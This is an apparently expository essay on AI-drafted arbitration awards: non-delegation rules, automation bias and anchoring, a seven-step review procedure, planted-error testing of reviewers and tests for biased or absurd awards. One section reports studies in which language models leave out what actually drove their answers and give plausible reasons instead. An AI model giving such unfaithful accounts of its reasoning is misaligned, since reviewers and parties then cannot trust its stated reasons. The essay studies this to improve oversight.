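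The range of cases has grown faster than the published evidence. In May 2026 the National Law Review described a service for construction claims of up to $25,000, with plans to add insurance disputes between health-care payers and providers next. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* still listed only construction cases in July. By late 2026 the product page also listed two-party, documents-only commercial cases. The figure of 1,500 training awards covers only construction, so it does not show how well the system handles other cases, such as a dispute over a distribution agreement.

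The institution offers personal accounts instead of data. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin describes testing the system's outputs with other construction lawyers during 2025 and coming to trust it. He saw the product closely, but he also sits on the panel of arbitrators who review its drafts. Another contributor, in the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, responds to the worry that arbitrators will rubber-stamp drafts. He prefers to believe that they will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true for the first few cases, but it is a weak reason to expect careful review once the service is routine.

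### What the non-delegation rule requires

Arbitral institutions agree that arbitrators must not delegate their decision to AI. The 2024 guidelines of the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their personal mandate to an AI tool and require them to analyse the facts, the law and the evidence independently. The Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC) and the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce Arbitration Institute (SCC) also reserve the decision to the arbitrator. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) summarises the AAA-ICDR's general guidance of March 2025, under which arbitrators must keep complete control of the decision and check AI output against primary sources. They must also disclose their use of generative AI if it materially affects the process or the reasoning.

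The texts differ over AI's role in the work that comes before the decision. In its 2025 guideline, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) advises arbitrators against delegating legal analysis, or the application of law to facts, to AI where this could influence the outcome. The AI Arbitrator does this work. An arbitrator who followed this advice strictly could use AI to organise the file but could hardly start from an AI-written analysis of each issue.

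The AAA-ICDR justifies its design by the parties' consent. Parties who choose the service agree that the AI system will make "a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews and finalises. In the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the human's task was "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed". This small change helps a winner who later has to defend the award, because it confirms that the parties agreed to a person who could change the result as well as certify it.

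The arbitrator must still decide the case when the parties have consented to a preliminary decision by AI. The institution tells users that a human arbitrator always decides the outcome, but this is true only if the arbitrator reconsiders the preliminary decision and would reverse it if they found it wrong. An arbitrator who only checks for obvious mistakes leaves the AI system's decision in place, which the parties did not agree to.

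The guidelines bind an arbitrator only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them, and the CIArb provides a template agreement and a template procedural order for doing so. Legislators may go further. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reported in 2026 that California had moved closer to becoming the first state to prohibit arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The AI Arbitrator does not offer binding arbitration in California. *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026) reports that the International Chamber of Commerce is also preparing a protocol that allows AI for efficiency but keeps the decision with the arbitrator.

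These texts do not specify how much checking an arbitrator must do for the decision to count as the arbitrator's own. One practical test is whether the arbitrator could explain, without looking at the draft, why the losing side lost and what its best argument was.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a false statement in the draft, such as a misquoted clause, or to overlook something the system left out, such as a defence missing from the list of issues. Careful reading helps catch false statements but does little to reveal omissions, because nothing in the text prompts the reviewer to look for them.

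A draft also acts as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgments towards it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists anchoring among the biases studied in judges. In a 2006 experiment it cites, Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled nine proposed about eight months on average, and those who rolled three proposed about five, even though the dice obviously had nothing to do with the case. A draft award is relevant, well organised and often right, so readers have good reason to give it some weight but cannot easily tell when they are giving it too much.

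The clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but it also produced a 7% rate of automation bias, in which experts abandoned a correct estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it appeared to make them more severe. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate to study anchoring, measured as a shift from the expert's unaided answer towards the AI's number.

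Arbitral institutions could copy this design. Each arbitrator would decide a set of closed cases without AI, then decide them again with an AI draft, and the institution would count how often the arbitrator changed a right answer to a wrong one. The test would need cases with clear answers, such as whether a party missed a contractual deadline or whether a cap on damages applies, because some legal questions have no equivalent of the reference value used to check a pathologist's estimate.

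Judges do not always follow a machine's advice. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received AI risk assessments in only some bail cases. The assessments did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. But a judge who is given a risk score still has to think through the case. A complete award with reasons leaves the reviewer much less to do, so the trial is only weak reassurance that reviewers will depart from an AI draft when they should.

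*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study done with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, covers a setting closer to arbitration. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. The study's lessons only partly apply to arbitration, because a reviewer of default judgments has one side's papers, while an arbitrator must also judge whether a draft treated two competing accounts fairly.

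Reviewers can miss errors even when they know what to look for. The graders of Arbitrus.ai did not notice that its citation to *Palmrose* was irrelevant, and a reader who checked only whether the case existed would have missed this too.

Experience with AI may not make reviewers better at checking its drafts. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. Regular users may have learned when AI is reliable, they may have stopped looking for errors after a long run of good output, or they may have used it more because they already trusted it. The survey result fits all three explanations, and only a test of how accurately these users judge AI output could distinguish them.

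The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the legal implications of this requirement. Awareness may not be enough, since dice rolls influenced Englich's participants even though they presumably knew the rolls were random. Changing the order in which an arbitrator reads the material is a more direct remedy.

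### Whether the stated reasons produced the result

Reviewers naturally judge a draft by its reasons. This works only if those reasons influenced the result, and experiments on language models give reviewers reason to doubt that they did.

Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task.

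In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a related test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer should not take length or detail as a sign of candour.

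Both studies used models that have since been replaced, so the exact rates may not hold today. They also used exam-style questions, but the weakness they found is still relevant to arbitration. An AI system might favour a party because it filed last, wrote the longer brief or is the larger company, and then give the notice clause as the reason for its decision. If that explanation is legally sound, a reviewer who reads only the reasons will find nothing wrong.

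The AI Arbitrator analyses the issues before it drafts the award, whereas Arbitrus.ai picks the winner first. Analysing first offers some protection, but the models in the 2025 study also wrote their reasoning first and still left out what had influenced them.

Institutions can test an AI system for hidden influences by rerunning a case with one thing changed at a time. The result should stay the same if they swap the parties' names, reverse the order of the briefs or pad one side's brief with repetition. It should usually change if they remove the fact that the draft treats as decisive. These checks belong in system testing rather than in each live case, since one arbitrator with a few hours cannot run enough variations to learn much.

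The reasons in an AI draft are most useful to the arbitrator when they are easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that, for AI advice in general, explanations rarely help people do better than the AI alone, and that they help mainly when they let the reader verify the answer. A plain sentence that cites page 14 of the contract is more useful to a reviewer than a persuasive paragraph with no citation. The AI Arbitrator's drafts cite the record, so the arbitrator can start by checking those citations.

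### A procedure for the arbitrator

The evidence on anchoring suggests that the arbitrator should form a view before seeing the machine's view. On a platform like the AI Arbitrator, this has to happen before the arbitrator opens the key issues, since the system has already framed the case by the time it produces a draft. A workable order is:

1. Compare the documents on the platform with the exhibits that each side's submissions mention, and ask about anything missing.
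2. Read the contract, both sides' submissions and the main exhibits, without the AI summaries.
3. Write a short, dated note that lists the issues, the provisional winner on each, the likely amount and the evidence that would change the result.
4. Have someone extract the draft's citations as a bare list. Check that each authority exists, that it contains what the draft attributes to it, and that it supports the point. Do the same for references to the record.
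5. Read the draft and compare it with the note, issue by issue. Where they differ, go back to the documents before reading the draft's explanation again.
6. Confirm that the draft answers every claim, counterclaim and defence, that the sums are right, and that it awards nothing the parties did not ask for.
7. Rewrite the reasons until they are the arbitrator's own, and then sign.

The fourth step needs the most discipline because it is easy to do badly. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* lists invented citations, unsupported conclusions and confident errors as familiar risks of unguided AI. Invented citations are the easiest to catch, since a search of a legal database will show whether a decision exists, yet the award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* was issued with several. Checking whether a real decision supports the point it is cited for takes longer, because somebody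 has to read it.

An arbitrator who checks authorities may also find new ones. Under the AAA-ICDR's rules, the arbitrator may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. Looking up a cited case is part of testing an argument, but relying on a decision that neither side mentioned could surprise both. Under the SVAMC's guidelines on a similar problem, an arbitrator should not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment. The AAA-ICDR's timetable has no stage for such comments, but the institution or the arbitrator may decide what to do in situations its rules do not cover.

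The provisional note may itself become an anchor. An arbitrator who has written "claimant wins" may read the draft for confirmation, and *Man and machine* also lists confirmation bias. The note should therefore include what would change the result. Writing it first also lets the arbitrator compare a separately formed view with the draft and see where they disagree. An arbitrator who reads the draft first can't make that comparison, because they don't know what they would have concluded without it.

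The other objection is cost. If the arbitrator reads the whole file, the AI system saves only the time of writing the award and organising the documents. That may be acceptable in a $25,000 dispute over a few invoices, where a careful reader can finish the file in two or three hours. In a dispute with thousands of pages, five hours of paid time is not enough for the first two steps, and the parties should either pay for more or accept that the human check is partial. An institution that advertises both a large saving and full human judgment should publish the hours its arbitrators spend on each case.

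The dated note can also serve as evidence. Parties in an AI Arbitrator case never see the draft, and the rules bar them from calling the arbitrator or the institution's staff to testify in later court proceedings. If the loser suspects that the arbitrator signed without thinking, both sides will struggle to prove what happened. Parties can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that the institution will keep the note, the AI draft and a comparison with the final award under seal, and release them only if a court asks. Some arbitrators will dislike this because it exposes private deliberations, but it would also make them less likely to skip the second and third steps.

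### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

An institution can measure how well its arbitrators catch mistakes by testing them on draft awards that contain known errors. It takes sound draft awards from closed or invented cases, alters some so that each contains one serious error, and mixes them with the unaltered drafts. Arbitrators review the drafts under the usual conditions without knowing which have been altered. The institution then counts the errors they caught and the correct drafts they made worse.

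Suppose the institution plants errors in 50 drafts and its arbitrators catch 30 of them, or 60%. The AI system later produces 1,000 real drafts, of which 200 reach the wrong result. If the arbitrators catch these at the same rate, they correct 120 and sign the other 80. If they change no correct results, 8% of the awards are wrong, compared with 20% without review.

The calculation can be written as a formula. If *N* is the number of drafts, *W* the number of wrong ones, *c* the catch rate and *s* the share of correct drafts that reviewers spoil, then:

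wrong awards issued = *W*(1 − *c*) + (*N* − *W*)*s*

The spoiling rate matters because correct drafts usually outnumber wrong ones. In the same example, a spoiling rate of 2% would add 16 wrong awards and bring the total to 96. At 15%, reviewers would spoil 120 correct drafts, as many as the wrong drafts they fixed, so the review would not reduce the number of wrong awards. Reviewers could plausibly spoil correct drafts, since people with AI help were right less often than the AI alone in the fake-review experiment that Broyde and Mei cite.

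A test with 50 planted errors is also small. If arbitrators catch 30, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 46% to 72%. Across that range, the number of wrong awards in the example would be between about 55 and 108.

An average can hide large differences between types of error. The same 30 catches might, for instance, break down like this:

| Type of planted error | Planted | Caught |
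|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 10 | 9 |
| Misread contract clause | 10 | 5 |
| Real authority that does not support the point | 10 | 3 |
| Defence left out | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 30 |

These reviewers are excellent at finding errors that a computer could also find, but poor at finding other kinds. If the 200 wrong drafts contained only the last three types of error, in equal numbers, the catch rate would drop to 11 in 30, and about 127 wrong awards would go out. An institution should therefore plant the kinds of error that its system actually makes. It can identify these by having experienced arbitrators decide a sample of cases from scratch and comparing their results with the AI drafts. This comparison also gives an estimate of *W*, which can't be obtained by planting errors.

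People who know they are being tested look harder than usual, and people searching for rare faults tend to miss more of them than people searching for common ones. A test in which half the drafts contain errors will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. Airport security deals with this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans during ordinary shifts. An arbitral institution could similarly include an occasional altered draft from a closed case among the live drafts it sends its arbitrators. It would have to tell them in advance that this may happen and pay them for the time. It should not alter drafts in live cases, where an uncaught error could reach the parties.

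The results would also help in interpreting the share of drafts that arbitrators change, which the AAA-ICDR has not published. In the example, arbitrators corrected 120 of 1,000 drafts, a change rate of 12%. If a better system produced only 120 wrong drafts and arbitrators caught them all, the change rate would be the same, but no wrong awards would be issued.

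## Testing an award for unfairness and absurdity

Tests with planted errors show whether arbitrators catch mistakes that somebody has already identified. In a live case nobody has marked the mistakes, and a draft can be accurate on every point and still reach a result that seems wrong. Suppose a building owner's engineer orders extra work, which costs the builder $80,000. The contract bars any claim for extra payment unless the builder sends notice through the owner's online portal within ten days of the order. The builder tries on day 10, but the portal is down. It sends the notice on day 11, and the AI draft dismisses the claim as late.

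The draft quotes the clause and counts the days correctly, yet most readers would feel that something has gone wrong. The arbitrator has to identify the fault before acting on that feeling, because evidence that reveals one kind of fault may be useless for finding another, and an arbitrator has no power to correct some faults.

### Four different faults

People use the word "unfair" for four different faults in an award. The procedure may have given a party no chance to answer a point that decided the case. The outcome may be biased, meaning that it depends on who the parties are. It may be legally wrong because it misapplies the contract or the law. Or it may be legally correct but absurd. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* finds the same problem in what people want from judges, where "fairness" covers several qualities, some of which conflict.

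| Fault | How it could arise in the notice dispute | What a non-lawyer can see | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair procedure | The draft relies on a server log that the builder never saw | The builder may notice an unfamiliar document in the award | The list of filings, with dates |
| Biased outcome | The system would have excused a large owner for the same delay | Nothing, from a single award | Repeated runs or many comparable awards |
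| Legally wrong outcome | The draft counts from the wrong day, or overlooks a rule that excuses the delay | The counting mistake, but probably not the missing rule | The contract, the correspondence and the applicable law |
| Absurd award | No rule excuses the delay, so the builder loses $80,000 because the owner's portal failed | The strange result | Evidence of what the clause was for, and a legal check that the result really is correct |

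Non-lawyers are therefore most useful for spotting absurd awards, but their reaction doesn't prove that an award is absurd. A deadline that looks petty may have a sound commercial reason that someone outside the construction industry may not know. An award that seems absurd may also be legally wrong instead. For example, a builder may miss a deadline because the owner's portal kept it from giving notice. If the law excuses the builder, the draft is legally wrong and the arbitrator can correct it. Otherwise, the arbitrator may have to leave the result as it is.

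### How the law deals with absurd results

Judges dealt with absurd results long before computers, and they have several ways of avoiding them. They sometimes apply the absurdity doctrine, which lets a court depart from a statute's literal words if following them would produce a result no legislature could have intended. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), prosecutors charged a Kentucky sheriff with obstructing the mail because he had arrested a mail carrier wanted for murder. The statute's words covered the arrest, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant to punish it.

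Courts reserve this doctrine for extreme cases, and some scholars would abandon it. John Manning argued in 2003 that statutes result from compromise, so a judge who corrects a strange result may undo a bargain needed to pass the law. The same objection applies to contracts. The owner in the notice dispute may have paid more for the building work in return for strict deadlines.

English courts have sometimes rejected the literal reading of a contract because its result was unreasonable, and sometimes enforced it anyway. In *Schuler v Wickman* (1973), a contract made it a "condition" that a sales agent visit six car makers every week. Read literally, this would have let the manufacturer end the whole agreement over one missed visit. The House of Lords rejected that reading, and Lord Reid reasoned that the more unreasonable a result is, the less likely it is that the parties intended it. But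 in *Arnold v Britton* (2015), the UK Supreme Court enforced leases of holiday chalets in which a £90 annual service charge rose by 10% a year, although the charge would pass £550,000 by 2072. The majority held that a court can't use commercial common sense to rewrite clear words because the bargain turned out badly.

American contract law has more specific rules for conditions such as the notice requirement. Two are in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law. Under section 245, a party can't rely on an unmet condition if its own breach contributed materially to the condition not being met. Under section 229, a court may excuse a condition that would cause a disproportionate loss, unless the condition was a material part of the bargain. An AI draft that discusses only the notice clause could miss both rules.

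An *ex aequo et bono* or *amiable compositeur* clause allows the arbitrator to decide based on fairness. If the parties have agreed to one, the arbitrator could award the builder its $80,000 even if no legal rule excused the delay. If they have not, and the arbitrator openly disregards the contract, the owner could argue that the award should be annulled.

American courts offer very little help against an unfair or absurd award once it has been issued. Some have annulled awards for "manifest disregard" of the law, a phrase from a passing remark in *Wilko v. Swan* (1953). The U.S. Supreme Court suggested in *Hall Street* that the phrase might only have been another name for the grounds in section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, and in 2010 it declined to decide whether manifest disregard survives. Among the federal appeals courts, the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits no longer accept it as a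 separate ground, while the Second and Ninth Circuits still apply it as an interpretation of section 10.

Even where courts still apply it, the manifest disregard test fits AI-made awards badly. The loser must generally show that the arbitrator knew of a clear rule and refused to apply it. If the AI system overlooks section 245 and the arbitrator signs without noticing, nobody has knowingly refused to apply it. An award is therefore easier to challenge under this test if the arbitrator understood the law and defied it than if the arbitrator never checked it. The test does not cover a truly absurd award, because such an award follows the law.

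The Ninth Circuit also annuls awards that are "completely irrational", but an award that applies the notice clause word for word would pass this test even if the result were absurd. The court asks whether the award draws its essence from the parties' agreement, and such an award clearly does.

### Whether AI systems follow rules too closely

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have run two experiments that bear on how often AI drafts will produce such results. In the first, reported in *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with precedent.

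Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Judges were influenced by the defendant's character and less by precedent than GPT-4o was. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. The researchers then tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Posner and Saran had Claude write and then lightly edited, the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

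Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute. For *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023), Spamann and Klerman had asked US federal judges which state's law applied to a car accident. Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened, and others had to apply South Dakota's standard, which selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. They also varied the accident's location and which party was more sympathetic. Posner and Saran gave the same task to GPT-5 and other models, and Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each followed the law.

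| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

On one reading, machines are more lawful than judges. Disputes with the same contract terms and facts should get the same answer, and judges who follow the law about half the time can't provide that. An owner and a builder who negotiated a ten-day limit may prefer a system that applies it every time.

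Posner favours the other reading, that good judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an injustice. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He suspects that models learn the "official story" of law, since judges publish formal reasons for their decisions and may leave out what moved them. The Claude-written summary suggested that AI might suit cases where rules should be applied strictly, and the two researchers added a note doubting that there were many.

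The second experiment gives this reading less support than the first. If the judges had been correcting harsh results, their departures from the law should have favoured the sympathetic party. Spamann and Klerman found no such bias, though they found some tendency to favour plaintiffs. Many judges who were supposed to apply the flexible South Dakota standard instead followed the old place-of-accident rule, which looks more like habit or confusion than wisdom. The first experiment does show judges responding to sympathy, but a convicted war criminal's pleasant character is no reason to think a legal rule has produced a bad result.

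The perfect scores also depend on how the researchers defined a correct answer. A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, explains that the original experiment assumed South Dakota's standard requires the law of the state where both parties lived. The experiment therefore counted judges who weighed the contacts differently as departing from the law, although a flexible standard exists to allow such weighing. The sample of judges was small, with about eight for each of the eight versions of the case.

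In the notice dispute, a rule's words conflict with its purpose. Neither experiment tested that kind of conflict, but *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) did. In one of its stories, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind man enters with a well-trained guide dog, which breaks the words of the rule but not its purpose. Another customer brings an unruly monkey, which breaks the purpose but not the words. Across 13 models, both the text and the purpose influenced the models' judgments of whether someone had broken the rule, much as they influenced people's. In one experiment, the researchers wrote new stories after the models' training had ended, to rule out memorised answers, and found the same pattern.

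So a model can ignore a defendant's charm and still recognise that a guide dog would not disturb a quiet lunch. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems can only apply rules literally. But the participants were members of the public judging very short stories, and writing an award is harder. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They averaged 72% on factual correctness but under 40% on legal reasoning, and they handled the purpose and context of rules poorly. One examiner commented that a model's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A reviewer should therefore not assume that a system considered a clause's purpose just because it can do so when asked.

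Better scores can't answer a more basic objection. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even an AI system that perfectly predicted a good judge's ruling would base it on correlations in legal texts, not on the reasons that make a ruling valid. If he is right, testing outcomes can show that an award is acceptable but not that the system judged the case. An arbitrator who reviews the draft and adopts their own reasons partly answers this objection.

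### What "wrong" means when reasonable people disagree

All these tests assume that a reviewer can tell a wrong result from a right one. In Letters Blogatory's *Against whatever this is*, a practising arbitrator objects that many disputes have no single right answer. He takes an example from the Arbitrus.ai paper, in which an employer refused severance pay because an employee had allegedly committed gross mismanagement and created a "toxic" workplace. No clear line separates gross mismanagement from the ordinary kind, so one arbitrator could find for the employer and another for the employee without either making a mistake. If the law always determined the answer, he writes, courts could decide every case without a trial.

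This objection is right about the severance claim, but not about everything in an award. Day 11 comes after day 10, and an arbitrator who writes otherwise is wrong. Whether the portal failure excuses the builder is more open. One practical test is to count an award as wrong if no competent arbitrator could reach its result on the same record. To apply it, an institution could give the file to several experienced arbitrators who haven't seen the draft. If all of them would pay the builder, a draft that refuses payment is probably wrong. If they split three to two, the draft is contestable, and the arbitrator who signs it must decide the point personally.

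An arbitrator may know every fact about the portal and still not know whether the builder ought to lose. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) calls this uncertainty about what one ought to do "normative uncertainty" and uses it to criticise both sides of the debate over machine decisions. The title refers to the ideal judge that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined.

Supporters of human judges often argue that the loser deserves to know how the judge really reached the decision, and that AI can't reliably explain this. Cox replies that human judges generally don't explain it either when they are unsure what they ought to do and respond rationally to their doubt. For example, an arbitrator torn over the notice clause might weigh both views before deciding, then write an award that presents only one. A reviewer therefore needs some other ground for trusting a human's stated reasons more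 than a machine's.

Supporters of machine decision-making argue that people are entitled only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox answers that building a machine usually means fixing its objective in advance, which assumes the designers already know what "better" means. Designers who pick one view of what is better ignore how much is at stake if that view is wrong. They can also violate dominance, the principle that nobody should choose an option that is worse on some plausible view and better on none.

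Put in numbers, the notice dispute shows both the appeal of her argument and its difficulty. Suppose the arbitrator is 60% confident that the clause defeats the claim and 40% confident that the portal failure excuses the builder. A system that always picks the likelier view dismisses the claim. If dismissal is wrong, though, the builder loses $80,000 for work it has done. If payment is wrong, the owner pays for work it ordered and received, and has lost only the benefit of one day's earlier notice, which might be worth $5,000. The expected harm is then:

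dismissing the claim: 0.4 × $80,000 = $32,000

paying the claim: 0.6 × $5,000 = $3,000

On these illustrative figures, the arbitrator should order the owner to pay the builder. But the owner can reply that it bargained for freedom from every late claim, so a wrongful payment costs it the full $80,000. The expected harm of ordering payment is then 0.6 × $80,000, or $48,000, and dismissing the claim is better. The arbitrator can't use the calculation to choose between these measures of the owner's loss, because the right measure is part of what the arbitrator is unsure about. Many lawyers would also object that an arbitrator must decide which reading is right and apply it, not hedge between two.

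Cox's criticism fits a system with a fixed objective better than a language model, which can set out both readings if someone asks. But a company chooses between those readings in advance if it instructs a model to apply contracts strictly or picks a model that tends to do so. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes choosing a model as exercising legal judgment in the old debate over whether a contract is a promise to keep or an option to pay damages instead. Parties who agree to an AI-made award should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the model on strict and lenient readings of common clauses.

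### Testing the late-notice award

To test for bias, the arbitrator can put the owner in the builder's position. Swapping only their names is not enough, because a builder and an owner have different roles. In the swapped case, the owner claims $80,000 for defective work, has ten days to give notice through the builder's portal, and gives it on day 11 because the portal was down. If the system excuses the owner but not the builder, the result appears to depend on who benefits.

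A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one run of each version proves little. Suppose the institution runs both versions 20 times, and the system dismisses the builder's claim in 18 runs and the owner's in 10. If the system treated the two alike, a gap at least that large would appear in about one comparison in 70.

The swap doesn't detect harshness that falls on everyone equally. If the system dismisses both claims in every run, it has shown no bias, but the builder's award is still just as absurd.

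The institution can widen the search by changing irrelevant facts, as in the earlier check for hidden influences. It can alter the builder's size or nationality, or which side's evidence comes first. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested evidence order, among other influences, because it is known to affect human judgments, including those of judges. The largest study of this kind, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed details such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Across 16 models, these changes altered the decisions often and in systematic directions. The study separates inconsistency, where an irrelevant change alters the answer, from bias, where the answers shift in a particular direction.

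Models that were more inconsistent tended to be less biased, so a system that gives consistent answers may still be unfair. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. The cases were criminal, and companies in a construction dispute have fewer personal characteristics that could bias a model, but the method is easy to apply to such disputes.

A test that varies irrelevant facts works only if someone first decides which facts are irrelevant. Hu and colleagues left some crimes out of particular tests because the fact being varied could matter legally, as a defendant's occupation can in a bribery case. In the notice dispute, the builder's closeness to bankruptcy looks like a plea for sympathy, but the size of the loss is relevant under section 229 of the *Restatement*, which covers disproportionate losses. The test also misses the influence of any fact that nobody thought to vary.

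The reruns should also include a version in which the portal was working. If the system dismisses the claim in that version too, the portal failure had no effect on the result, even if the draft discusses it at length. A strict reading of the clause could justify giving the failure no weight, but the arbitrator should decide that point personally.

Comparing the draft with similar awards can show whether it is unusual. Suppose an institution's archive holds 40 awards about notices up to three days late, and the arbitrators excused the delay in 26 of them. The owner had contributed to the delay in 10 of the 40, and the arbitrators excused it in 9 of those. The draft's dismissal would then differ from the result in 9 of the 10 closest cases. The arbitrator should read the one exception, because it may have involved a stricter clause or a builder who could have sent the notice by email.

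Archives of earlier awards can also mislead. Parties often settle clear cases, so awards over-represent difficult ones, and a mistake that arbitrators commonly make will look like the normal result. The judges in the car accident experiment differed in their decisions, which suggests that a departure from the majority is not always an error. Agreement with earlier awards is even weaker evidence if AI systems wrote them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people assess legal analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. The models' agreement with one another on how comprehensive the analyses were was 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.09 for the people. But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus.

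These comparisons don't test whether the result makes sense. To judge that, the arbitrator has to consider the purpose of the notice clause. Such a clause usually lets the owner inspect the work while the evidence is fresh, control its budget, or cancel the extra work before costs rise. Here the owner's engineer ordered the work, so the owner already knew about it. If the owner could still do on day 11 everything it could have done on day 10, the dismissal serves none of those purposes.

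The owner can reasonably reply that a fixed deadline also prevents arguments about whether a delay did any harm, so a notice one day late counts as late even if the delay was harmless. The main weakness of the test is that someone who wants the builder to win can always choose a purpose that favours the builder. The arbitrator should look for evidence of the purpose in the contract and the negotiations, and ask the parties about it. The contract may also resolve the whole problem, for example by allowing notice by email when the portal fails.

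A reviewer could ask a chatbot whether a reasonable person would find the result absurd. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, explores whether models can predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness. Researchers at Duke University found that chatbots did this well in some areas but showed worrying trends, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026). However, a result isn't absurd if even a few reasonable people would defend it, so the range of opinion matters as much as the average. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of how models fill gaps in contracts, found much more disagreement among people than among models. Nunes and colleagues also found that models' answers varied less than people's, even after adjusting the models' settings to match them. So even if twenty chatbot answers call the dismissal absurd, a sizeable minority of people may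 defend it.

How the clause is presented can matter too. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gave models 500 scenarios and asked whether each broke a particular rule from a set of 57 that OpenAI wrote for its own models. The models found violations less often when they saw the full set than when they saw the rule alone. This may not hold for contract clauses, but an arbitrator who pastes only the notice clause into a chatbot could get a stricter answer than one who supplies the whole contract.

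If the dismissal still looks absurd after these tests, the arbitrator should re-examine the law. The builder may have an excuse under section 245 if the owner breached a duty to keep the portal running, or under section 229 if the exact deadline was not a material part of the bargain. If neither side has raised these points, the arbitrator should let both comment first, as with any new authority.

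If no excuse applies and the parties have not authorised a decision based on fairness, the arbitrator has to dismiss the claim. The arbitrator can at least state in the award that the portal failed and that they considered the failure, and explain why the contract allowed no relief. The builder's next contract should extend the deadline by a day for every day the portal is down.

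## Asking a court to annul or refuse to enforce an AI-made award

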